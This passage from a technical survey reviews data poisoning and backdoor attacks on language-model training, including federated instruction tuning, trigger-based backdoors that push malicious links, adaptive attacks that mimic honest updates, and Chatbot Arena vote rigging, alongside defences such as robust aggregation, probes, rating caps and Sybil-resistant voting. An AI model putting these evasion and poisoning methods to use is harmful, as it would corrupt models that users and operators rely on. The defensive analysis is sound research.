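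An experiment tested the idea on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. When members could change both text and label, they controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, which was between 1% and 5% of all the data, depending on the skill. Even then, they couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

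Technically, this is a backdoor whose trigger is the formatting mark. The freelancers' method would work just as well for someone selling fake qualifications, and the training data would look the same. A defence that stops the fraud by limiting the trigger's influence will also stop the freelancers.

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found such an effect from a privacy measure. Differentially private training limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person. On résumés, bank records and two image datasets, groups needed more members to succeed when privacy was stronger. Enough noise to suppress a sizeable group also makes the model less accurate. The researchers warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting its users, but they found no specific evidence that any has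 done so.

Several groups may also act at once. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) describes how labels compete for each signal. If 2% of people attach one label to a signal and another 3% attach a different label to it, the smaller group has no guarantee of success. If both groups want the same label, they have the strength of 5%. This example ignores sampling error, imperfect training and the rest of the population. Battiloro and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated data and US Census data. Their theory covers classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so it applies only loosely to an assistant that writes its own answers.

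### Does coordination justify discounting a rating?

The case for discounting organised ratings is that an operator usually wants to know what its users in general prefer, and organised raters can be heavily over-represented. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 100,000 users agree to rate a certain kind of answer, and only 1% of the others rate it. The organised group is 1% of users but supplies just over half of the ratings. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) notes that a learning algorithm can withstand any single dishonest person and still be vulnerable to a group. It calls for reliable algorithms that serve the majority interests of consumers.

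The opposing argument is that people who have little power alone often have to organise to be heard. If blind users agreed to mark down answers that their screen readers can't handle, their ratings would be correct, even though they were coordinated and unrepresentative. The operator would also have a conflict of interest, since it would decide which complaints about its own product to ignore. And a penalty for coordination would mostly fall on people who organise openly, because someone who pays for ratings can hide the coordination by telling each rater to act at a different time and vary the wording.

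Organising real people is also harder than it may seem. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, each member gives up $c$ to join a group, and people who stay out still get a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate exceeds $c/(1-\gamma)$. If $c$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, self-interest alone would lead people to join only if the group already succeeded more than 40% of the time. One person with a hundred accounts doesn't have this problem. A large group of real volunteers is therefore some evidence that its members care, but not that they are right.

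Over-representation seems to justify giving organised ratings less weight, but not ignoring them. An operator that knew the 1,000 users were 1% of its users could count their ratings as 1% of the total, which treats them like everyone else, though it would rarely know their share precisely. To discard ratings altogether, the operator needs another reason, such as fake accounts or a false claim, and coordination is then at most a reason to look more closely. A false claim about a medicine should not enter the training data even if everyone who upvoted it was sincere and acted alone.

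There is little evidence on how existing defences affect the two kinds of group. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users who jointly alter their inputs to correct a classifier's harmful mistakes. It found that a platform's defences could block them, but with some loss of the platform's own accuracy. According to the paper, it is an open empirical question whether such defences obstruct people correcting a harm more than people causing one. Excluding a participant also loses any honest data they would have supplied. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness* (2026) aims to measure this loss separately from the damage done by an attack, in networks of a few hospitals where one large centre may hold much of the data. An operator that bans the members of a campaign likewise loses their honest ratings on every other subject.

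## Tests of robust aggregation on language models

Robust aggregation did badly in the first of the experiments on language models. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, had clients jointly train a model on written requests and answers. The malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and six existing defences barely protected the model. Later studies report much better results, though they changed the attack, the model or the information available to the defence.

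### Harmful answers that look like helpful ones

Ye and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Three of their ten clients were malicious, each client held 500 examples, and the server picked three clients at random in each of 100 rounds. The honest clients trained on real conversations from a public collection, either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients took harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or had another language model write them. They then trained exactly as instructed, so the attack used poisoned data but no crafted updates.

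The clients used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each client sends only the thin matrices to the server.

After training, the researchers gave the model harmful requests and had an automated judge classify its answers. The table shows the percentage judged safe when the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat data.

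| | Attack data from BeaverTails | Attack data written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Plain average | 26.0% | 11.4% |
| Median | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 9.6% |
| Krum | 27.9% | 16.7% |
| DnC | 25.4% | 12.1% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 12.1% |
| Residual reweighting | 23.7% | 10.2% |

The model's score for helpfulness hardly changed. With 50 and 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, the attack worked about as well.

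The paper's abstract reports a 70% loss of safety and a recovery of at most 4 points from existing defences, but its detailed results differ. In the main experiments, the largest fall in the automated judge's safety score was 54.8 points, and the best existing defence recovered 5.4. On a cruder test that looks for fixed phrases, one defence recovered 15 points. The abstract therefore understates how much safety the defences recovered, though they still left the model far less safe than it had been.

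Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a similarity between honest and malicious training. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer dangerous requests the same way. Both push the parameters away from refusing, so the updates look alike. To check this, the researchers compared the directions of ten clients' updates, two for each of three honest and two malicious datasets. The malicious clients didn't form a visible group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

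Random selection also made the test harder for the defences. When a server picks three clients from ten and three of the ten are malicious, malicious clients form the majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or about 18% of rounds. No rule that relies on an honest majority can be expected to work in those rounds.

### Repairing the model after training

Since the server couldn't tell which clients to exclude, Ye and colleagues let the attack happen and repaired the model afterwards. The repair has four steps:

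1. The server finishes federated training with whatever aggregation rule it normally uses.
2. It prompts a language model to write harmful requests that a malicious user might make, and ordinary requests that a curious user might make.
3. The same language model answers both kinds. For each harmful request, the server adds a note that the question is dangerous and asks for a safe response.
4. The server fine-tunes the aggregated model on 1,000 of these examples for 500 steps. The ordinary examples are there to keep it from becoming less helpful.

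When an outside model wrote the examples, the share of safe answers rose to between 72.5% and 84.2% in the four main experiments, a gain of up to 71.7 points. When the damaged model wrote its own examples, the share reached 58% to 73%, but the model sometimes became less helpful. Examples taken from an existing dataset helped much less, and in one case only 13% of the model's answers were safe.

This is a strong result for a procedure that uses only 1,000 examples. But the repair also raised safety from 43% to 75% in a model that nobody had attacked, so part of the gain comes from adding safety training that the honest clients' data lacked, rather than from undoing the attack. The server also has to know what kind of damage to repair. If a feedback campaign had taught the model a false claim about a kitchen appliance, training it on examples of refusing dangerous requests would probably leave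 the claim in place.

### A probe trained to recognise the attack

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on newer models and reached a different conclusion about whether malicious updates can be detected. Their defence uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a client's LoRA update and estimates the probability that it is malicious. Before federated training starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and trains the probe on their labelled updates. The probe looks only at the $B$ matrices in the model's first layer. It scales them to length one, giving a vector $\tilde{x}$, and computes

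$$s = \sigma(a^\top\tilde{x} + c),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the numbers it has learned. The server gives suspicious clients less weight and skips a round if nearly all the selected clients look suspicious.

In the best version, each client also trains a "shadow" copy of the LoRA matrices, which the probe inspects but the server never adds to the model. This version caught at least 99.3% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of honest ones, even when half of the ten clients were malicious. A simpler version that inspected each client's final update caught all malicious updates but wrongly flagged 2.5% to 17% of honest ones.

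The probe's success is consistent with the earlier comparison, which showed no visible groups. Suppose honest updates vary randomly in 10,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and malicious updates are shifted by 1 in a single coordinate. The squared distance averages 200 between two honest updates and 201 between an honest and a malicious one. The squared distance has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a rule based on distance will miss the difference. In the shifted coordinate alone, the gap is ten standard deviations, so a probe that has learned to read that coordinate can detect it.

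The method depends on labels, which are also the main weakness of the test. Tao and colleagues excluded overlapping examples, but the probe learned from the same datasets that the attackers later used. They report no test in which attackers knew about the probe and tried to avoid it. A probe trained for one model may not work on another, and the method assumes that clients start from the same random LoRA values used for the probe's training data.

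In the shadow version, a federated client runs the shadow training itself, so a dishonest client could train the shadow copy on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. An assistant's operator would avoid this by running the shadow training itself, but would still need labelled examples of the campaign it wanted to catch.

### The same attack on two models

Tao and colleagues also tested existing defences on two models, and their results weaken the claim that such defences fail on language models in general. The next table gives the percentage of answers judged safe when three of ten clients trained on machine-written harmful answers and the other seven trained on LMSYS-Chat.

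| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8% | 96.7% |
| Plain average | 12.3% | 31.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.6% | 48.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 15.4% | 60.6% |
| DnC | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| FoolsGold | 12.3% | 23.9% |
| FLAME | 14.8% | 69.2% |
| Probe with shadow training | 79.0% | 96.4% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, shortens long updates and adds noise. It gained 2.5 points on Llama and 38 on Qwen. Both tests used the same data, number of clients and share of attackers, so the difference must come from the models or from how they respond to training. Tao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traditional statistical defences fail in this kind of training. That conclusion fits their Llama results much better than their Qwen results.

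One possible reason is that Qwen refused harmful requests far more reliably from the start. If a model already refuses, harmful training has to undo a behaviour that honest training leaves alone, so the two kinds of update may differ more. This is a guess that the study didn't test. If it is right, robust aggregation could work better on a commercial assistant, which has already had safety training, than it did on Llama 2.

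### Poison in every client's data

The first two studies put all the poison in a few clients. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumed that every client was an honest organisation but some of the users supplying its data were malicious. This is closer to a feedback campaign, because the attackers contribute only data and someone else does the training.

The researchers divided question-answering data among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. Each poisoned example contained a trigger and an answer that urged the reader to click a malicious link. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, or text rewritten in the style of the Bible. The researchers tested each trigger on four datasets, for a total of 16 tests.

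With plain averaging, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 tests. That count barely changed under the three robust rules, at 13 with the trimmed mean and 12 each with Krum and the median. One exception was a dataset on which the Bible-style trigger worked 99% of the time with plain averaging but only 8% to 19% of the time with the robust rules.

The robust rules generally failed because the clients resembled one another, so the poisoned updates did not stand out. If every client's data is 10% poisoned, every update carries some of the backdoor, and the median of 25 such updates is still poisoned.

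ProtegoFed, the proposed defence, therefore inspects examples instead of clients. Before training, each client computes the gradient of each of its examples for one small LoRA matrix in the last layer. It then applies a cosine transform to separate broad patterns in the gradient from fine ones. The researchers expect a backdoor to show up mainly in the broad patterns, because it links many different inputs to one output, which is simple for a model to learn.

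The client then groups its examples and sends the centre of the largest group to the server. The server groups the centres from all clients and sends back the centre of the largest group. Each client adds this point to its own data, groups the data again and keeps only the examples in the same group as the point. The server's step helps clients with unusually bad data. When 60% of clients had mostly poisoned examples from two separate attackers, the server's step raised the share of poison found from 11% to 99%.

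In the 16 main tests, ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the triggers stopped working entirely. The filter lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one point. It also stopped the backdoor in tests on nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It fails when poison makes up most of the data on all clients.

Zhao and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, which used a single trigger for four different outputs to make the backdoor look less simple. The filter's detection rate fell to 62%. But the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without the filter, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would catch a varied attack that worked. Members of a feedback campaign could introduce similar variety by rewarding hundreds of differently worded answers that all favour one product, with no fixed sentence to make their gradients similar.

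When the researchers also had 40% of clients send malicious updates, ProtegoFed alone left the trigger working about 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed, which filters whole updates by their frequency patterns, reduced this to zero. Filtering examples and filtering updates therefore seem to solve different problems, and a federated system may need both. An assistant's operator has an easier task in one respect, because it holds all the examples in one place. GraCeFul, an earlier filter, works best on such pooled data. It found only 47% to 79% of the poison when Zhao and colleagues split one dataset among ten clients.

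### When coordinated clients resemble one another

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed in *FedGraph* that clients planting the same backdoor can send updates that are more alike than honest clients' updates, because the malicious clients share a goal while honest clients have different data. Their defence links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, exceeds 0.8. It then computes three numbers for each client: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest. The server looks for a majority group with similar numbers and excludes everyone else.

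In one round with six honest and four malicious clients, each malicious client was linked only to the other three, and the honest clients had no links. In another round, each honest client was linked only to the other five honest clients. FedGraph could separate the groups both times because the six honest clients had nearly identical descriptions.

The tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with ten clients that all took part in every round. Up to four clients were malicious. They poisoned half of their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2, which is a mild gradient-level attack. The researchers combined five kinds of trigger with four goals: making the model answer dangerous requests, insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or misclassify the mood of a sentence.

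In the test with insulting answers on Llama, FedGraph caught an average of 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed each caught less than a quarter of the malicious clients and excluded about half of the honest ones. Every round had an honest majority, so unlucky client selection can't fully explain the earlier failures on Llama.

The abstract's claim that FedGraph consistently held attack success below 10% is too strong. In the misclassification tests, attack success was between 29% and 50%. However, FedGraph's models made the target error about as often without the trigger, so most of this seems to be ordinary inaccuracy. A few other results are harder to attribute to inaccuracy, such as the 21% attack success on Llama for one trigger meant to elicit dangerous answers.

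FedGraph needs several attackers to compare, so when there was only one malicious client, it caught that client only 30% to 40% of the time. With three malicious clients, it usually caught 73% to 80% of them, but it caught only 17% for one trigger. The attack using that trigger succeeded about a third of the time, much as it did under plain averaging. Detection also became less reliable when honest clients' data differed greatly.

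Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that using fewer clients or less poison makes an attack harder to detect but also weaker. Their measurements broadly support this, although one trigger still worked 37% of the time with a single malicious client and no defence. They did not test attackers who deliberately made their updates different from one another, the obvious way to avoid a defence based on similarity.

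The general quality of the trained models is also in doubt. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a well-trained model usually scores in the single or low double digits on ordinary prose. These models scored about 256,000 under plain averaging and 353 under FedGraph. Either the test text was very unusual or training had badly damaged the models, so FedGraph might behave differently on a system fit for release.

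### Attacks that imitate honest updates

A gradient-level attacker can try to hide by copying the pattern of honest updates. In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can collect other clients' updates over several rounds. The attacker links similar updates in a graph, trains a neural network to model those links, and then searches for an update that does as much harm as possible while staying similar enough to the honest ones to be accepted.

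In the test, two of six clients tried to make a news classifier label business articles as sport. They did almost nothing in the first rounds, and the error rate on the target articles stayed below 2%. They then attacked, and the rate reached 60% while overall accuracy stayed around 83%. Both attackers remained above the server's similarity threshold throughout.

Although the title mentions large language models, the experiment tested only one kind of defence, and it used DistilBERT, a small classifier that doesn't generate text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about FedGraph or a trained probe. The timing of the attack could still be a problem for two of the three versions of Safe-FedLLM, because they fix each client's weight after 20 rounds. A client that behaved well until then could keep its full weight while attacking for the remaining 80 rounds.

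The people in a feedback campaign can't craft updates like this, but they can still blend in by honestly rating many ordinary answers alongside the few they care about.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how similar the malicious clients' training data was. In the FedGraph tests, malicious clients trained on the same trigger and the same kind of output, which gave their updates a shared direction. In the first study, malicious clients trained on many different harmful requests without a trigger, and their updates did not stand out.

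FoolsGold penalises clients whose updates are too similar, so its results help show whether coordinated attackers send similar updates. It did not help against the first study's attack on Llama 2. On Qwen, it raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 61% when the harmful data came from BeaverTails, but lowered it from 31% to 24% when a model had written the data. Coordination alone therefore doesn't guarantee similar updates, and the similarity appears to depend on the model and the data.

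The defences also worked from different information. Krum and the median had only the updates from the current round. The probe had labelled examples of the attack, and ProtegoFed had a gradient for every training example. The two defences with more information did best, but neither was tested against a strong attacker who knew how it worked.

Robust aggregation also depends on how poisoned ratings are spread across updates, which an assistant's operator can control and a federated server cannot. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to a campaign and every account supplies the same number of ratings. If the operator computes one update per account, 10% of the updates are poisoned and the rest are clean, as a robust rule requires. If it instead divides the ratings at random into 25 large batches, about 10% of every batch is poisoned, which recreates the situation in which Krum and the median failed.

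### From written answers to ratings

None of these five studies computed updates from users' ratings or preference labels. Their clients trained on examples paired with an answer treated as correct, and the attackers wrote their answers or chose them from a dataset. Chen, Xu and colleagues name reinforcement learning from human feedback as future work. Jiang and colleagues trained on preferences in a federated system, but without dishonest clients.

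Results for written answers may not carry over, because a preference label has a different effect on the parameters. In the simplified log-linear model, a DPO record pushes along the difference between the features of the two answers. Let $u$ stand for the features that all direct, detailed answers share, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the features specific to two helpful answers. An honest user who chooses between them produces a push along

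$$(u+v_1)-(u+v_2)=v_1-v_2,$$

and the shared part disappears. A malicious user who prefers a harmful answer with features $u+v_3$ to a refusal with features $r$ produces a push along $u+v_3-r$, which keeps it. The similarity that hid the attackers in the first study might therefore be weaker in preference tuning. But if a campaign prefers one restaurant recommendation to another, the shared part cancels there too, and its labels could look like anybody else's.

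Robust aggregation would be harder if each user left only a few ratings. A client in the first two studies held 500 examples, while an ordinary user might leave five ratings. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an update based on five ratings would be about ten times as noisy as one based on 500, if the individual gradients vary equally. Honest users' updates would then differ widely even if the users agreed about everything, and a campaign's updates would be harder to distinguish from honest ones.

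## Limiting what one account, or many, can contribute

When users leave only a few ratings each, comparing their updates reveals little about who is honest. An operator can still set a fixed limit on how much any one account can change the model. Norm bounding, which applies the same idea to federated clients, is probably the part of robust aggregation that carries over most directly to user feedback, because the operator only needs to know which ratings came from the same account.

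### Caps on ratings

The simplest limit is a cap on how many ratings each account can add to the training set. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data with privacy guarantees, describes applying a cap before training by choosing the largest set of examples in which no user has more than $b$. If each example belongs to one user, the operator keeps $b$ examples from anyone who has more. The choice is harder when an example belongs to several people, as in a group chat, because it counts toward the cap of each person.

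If each account can contribute at most $b$ ratings, an attack that needs $N$ ratings needs at least $N/b$ accounts. Hilel and colleagues used about 100 poisoned examples to change which news story a small model preferred. If 100 were also enough for a commercial assistant, an attacker would need at least 20 accounts under a cap of five ratings per account.

Caps also discard honest ratings. Suppose 900 honest users leave two ratings each and 100 enthusiasts leave 50 each, which makes 6,800 in total.

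| Cap per account | Accounts needed to supply 100 ratings | Honest ratings kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,800 |
| 50 | 2 | 6,800 |
| 5 | 20 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

A cap of five discards two-thirds of the honest ratings. This may matter less than the size of the loss suggests, because all the discarded ratings come from enthusiasts, who would otherwise supply 74% of the data.

Limits on each client's data worked well in the 2021 simulations of production systems, but the attackers in those simulations wanted to lower overall accuracy. A campaign with one specific aim would have only modest difficulty finding 20 accounts.

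### Clipping and user-level privacy

A cap treats all ratings alike, although some change the model more than others. The operator can instead limit the change itself. It adds up the gradients $g_i$ of all the ratings from account $u$, and shortens the sum if it is longer than a chosen length $C$:

$$g_u=\sum_{i\in u} g_i, \qquad \tilde g_u = g_u\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_u\|}\right).$$

Suppose every gradient has length one and $C=1$. If an account rewards the same claim ten times, its gradients point the same way, and clipping their sum removes nine-tenths of its length. If another account rates ten unrelated answers, its gradients are roughly at right angles, so their sum is shorter and clipping removes about two-thirds of it. Clipping each rating's gradient separately would not change either account's contribution, because each gradient is already within the limit.

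The same choice arises in differential privacy, which combines clipping with random noise. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) contrasts record-level privacy, which protects each training example, with user-level privacy, which protects everything that one user supplied. User-level privacy also limits a user's influence. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one user's data, and let $S$ be any set of possible trained models. A training procedure $\mathcal M$ has user-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ privacy if

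$$P(\mathcal M(D')\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(\mathcal M(D)\in S)+\delta.$$

$S$ could be the set of all models that recommend a certain quack medicine. Suppose training without the attacker would produce such a model 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one account can raise that to at most 1.1%.

The protection weakens quickly as the number of accounts grows, because $k$ accounts can change the probability by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit rises to 7.4% for 20 accounts and exceeds 100% for 50, at which point it provides no protection. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit exceeds 100% with only five accounts.

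*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this factor to certify how many dishonest users a classifier can tolerate. If the classifier gives its top label an average confidence $F_A$ and the runner-up $F_B$, and $\delta$ is zero, the top label cannot change as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln(F_A/F_B)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, that allows 10 dishonest users when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 but only 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Tolerating 20 would require an $\varepsilon$ below 0.055. The certificate is weaker in practice than it sounds, because these confidences are averages over the random noise in training, whereas an operator trains and releases one model.

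Stronger privacy also reduces accuracy. According to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), user-level privacy can cause a major drop in performance, especially when the training data come from few users. Studies of it commonly use around 100,000 users. It also complicates training, because the operator has to sample users first and then a few examples from each. A large assistant has enough users, but the noise that hides a campaign by 20 users would equally hide 20 users reporting a real fault.

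### Trust scores and the SafetyMix study

Caps and clipping treat every account alike, but an operator could also give less weight to accounts that have rated badly before. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a benchmark called SafetyMix. The task was to learn from users' labels whether a chat message was safe or unsafe.

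The researchers took messages that paid workers had written and labelled, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. To make the task hard, they trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on only 200 messages. They tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

All the filters checked whether users' labels matched a model's predictions. The researchers divided the training data into several parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. One filter dropped every label that differed from the model's prediction. Another dropped all the data from any user whose labels differed too often. A third did both. A softer version scored each example based partly on the example itself and partly on the same user's other examples.

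The table gives error rates for two kinds of troll. Ordinary trolls flipped 80% of their labels. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only harmful messages, chosen to be hard to recognise, and marked them all safe.

| Filter | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users and examples | 12% | 28% |
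| Soft score | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, judging users and examples together cut the error from 31% to 12%. One disputed label could be a model's mistake, but eight disputed labels out of ten from the same person are strong evidence of trolling. Removing whole users worked less well on its own, which Ju and colleagues attribute to losing the correct labels that part-time trolls gave. When there were no trolls, the filters raised the error from 4% to as much as 6%.

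Against gaslight trolls, all three user-based filters made things worse, probably because the model used for checking had learned from the trolls. It had never seen the messages it was checking, but it had trained on similar messages from other trolls, all marked safe, so its predictions tended to match the trolls' labels. The detection figures for the filter on single examples support this explanation. That filter caught 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of what it removed came from helpers, so it did worse than deleting examples at random.

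The filter on whole users does not fit this explanation. It removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing from anyone else, yet it produced the highest error of all. Ju and colleagues suggest that difficult messages and imbalanced labels may be part of the problem, since no helper had labelled such messages correctly. That doesn't fully explain why removing so much bad data did harm.

A feedback campaign would resemble the gaslight trolls more than the ordinary ones. If 100 ratings reward the same false claim and the operator splits its data into ten parts, it will check each group of ten with a model trained on the other 90. The operator could avoid this by using a model that wasn't trained on any of the new ratings, such as the previous release. Ju and colleagues did something similar when they used a safety classifier trained on other data to score 527 messages from real conversations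 with Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. Taking each user's other messages into account again improved detection. But the previous release may not have been trained on any information about an obscure product, which would leave no basis for flagging a false claim about it.

The study is old and its classifier is tiny, so its error rates can't be used to predict those of current assistants. Its task also had right answers, whereas users can reasonably disagree about which of an assistant's responses are good. A trust score based on disagreement would therefore penalise honest people with unusual tastes.

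### One person with many accounts

Every limit so far assumes that an attacker cannot easily get more accounts. The simplest defence is to check identities, but *DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, lists problems with each check it reviews. Asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and drives users away. Text-message codes fail if the attacker can get cheap phone accounts. Attackers can pass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out bots, by posting them on their own websites for visitors to solve.

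Sites that rely on votes are also easier to overwhelm than you would expect from their size, because only about 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. Yu and colleagues estimate that a site would need 10 to 100 million honest users to outvote 100,000 hijacked computers, even if each computer had only one account. The same presumably applies to an assistant, because its users rate few of its answers.

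An operator could ignore ratings from new accounts. This would delay an attacker who registered new accounts, but it wouldn't stop one who took over old accounts, as the spammers at the webmail provider did. The operator could also look for sudden bursts of ratings on one subject, although a news event would cause those too.

It could also look for accounts that behave alike, as FedGraph does with federated clients. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows that this can fail. In its simulations, fake hospitals joined a group of real ones. The median and Krum failed once half of the participants were fake. FoolsGold, which penalises similar updates, resisted any number of identical fakes. But it failed when each fake added its own random noise, because the fakes then looked less alike than the real hospitals, whose updates shared a clinical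 signal. Identity checks would keep out fake hospitals, but they would not stop a real one from inverting its labels, an attack the study also tested.

Detecting a few accounts among many is hard even with a good test. Suppose a campaign has 20 accounts among a million, and a test catches 90% of campaign accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It flags 18 campaign accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. Now suppose the campaign accounts all rated one obscure product, which 200 honest users also rated. If the operator tests only the accounts that rated that product, the test flags 18 campaign accounts and two honest ones. Searching within a subject wrongly flags far fewer accounts, but the operator has to know which subject to search.

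### Schemes that limit fake votes

Some proposed vote-counting methods come with guarantees even when an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes one called SumUp, which uses the links between users who know each other. An attacker can freely link fake accounts to one another, but has to persuade real people to link to the fake accounts. Tran and colleagues call a link from an honest user to a dishonest account an attack edge.

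SumUp starts from a trusted account that collects the votes. Each vote reaches the collector along a path of links, and each link can carry a limited number of votes. Links near the collector have extra capacity so that they don't block honest votes, while links farther away carry one vote each. If 10,000 fake accounts sit behind 20 distant attack edges (links between honest and fake accounts), only 20 of their votes get through. In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp limited fake votes to the number of attack edges and still collected more than 90% of honest votes. The guarantee is probabilistic and can fail if an attack edge is close to the collector.

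Yu and colleagues consider this limit too loose. If each user has ten links and an attacker takes over 0.1% of users, the number of attack edges equals 1% of the number of users, which may be as many as the honest users who vote on an item. A more basic problem for an assistant is that most of its users have no links to one another.

Yu and colleagues' own system, DSybil, needs no social network. It recommends items, such as news stories, to one user at a time and learns whom to trust from that user's verdicts. When voters whom the user already trusts have given enough support to an item, nobody gains any further trust from it. This makes it hard for fake accounts to build up trust by voting for things that are obviously good. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most of order

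$$D\log M,$$

where $M$ is the largest number of fake accounts voting on any item and $D$ is roughly the number of honest users needed to cover most of the good items. Going from a thousand fake voters to a billion only triples the logarithm. In a simulation based on a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with 10 billion fake voters per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones.

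DSybil's definition of a fake account includes bribed and stolen ones, so its guarantee doesn't depend on identity checks. The guarantee requires one trustworthy user to say afterwards whether each item was good. For an assistant, a company's staff could do this on questions with clear answers, but they could check only a small share of the ratings.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes the Influence Limiter, which lets raters earn influence over time and keeps the net damage an attacker can do below a fixed amount. Because the limit applies to net damage, an attacker running a targeted campaign can improve many predictions, then use the influence earned to promote one false claim without exceeding the limit. Guarding against more fake raters also means discarding more information from genuine ones.

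Incompatible tastes are less of a problem if each person can be served separately. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another, with a guarantee that holds for every group of honest users at once. That works because each group can follow its own judgement, whereas an operator that trains one model on everybody's ratings has to settle on a single result.

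### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of coordinated rating come from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a Bradley–Terry score for each model. Many reward models are based on the same formula, although a leaderboard estimates one number per model and a reward model has to score every possible answer.

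The ranking can depend on very few votes even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing three votes in 100,000 (0.003%), chosen for their effect on the ranking, was enough to change which model came first. An operator could use the same method to audit a result by finding the ratings it depends on and having someone read them.

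*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated what it would take to rig a leaderboard. The attacker first has to identify which model wrote an answer, which simple classifiers based on word counts could do with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes whenever the target model appears and otherwise abstains. The study simulated the attack offline using the site's voting records.

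| Change in rank | Votes cast | Prompts sent, including those without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, though its results include exceptions, such as 1,236 votes to go from fourth to third. An attacker needs many more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears.

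*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. An attacker who wants model A to overtake model B can also vote for a third model over B, which helps A by lowering B's score. In an idealised simulation, an attacker using every vote to help the target model raised it about ten places with 20,000 votes, compared with four when voting only in comparisons that included it.

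### What the leaderboard defences cost

The 2025 study of mitigations describes the attacker's total cost with a formula that also fits a feedback campaign. If an attack needs $N$ actions and the site allows $m$ per account,

$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m\rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

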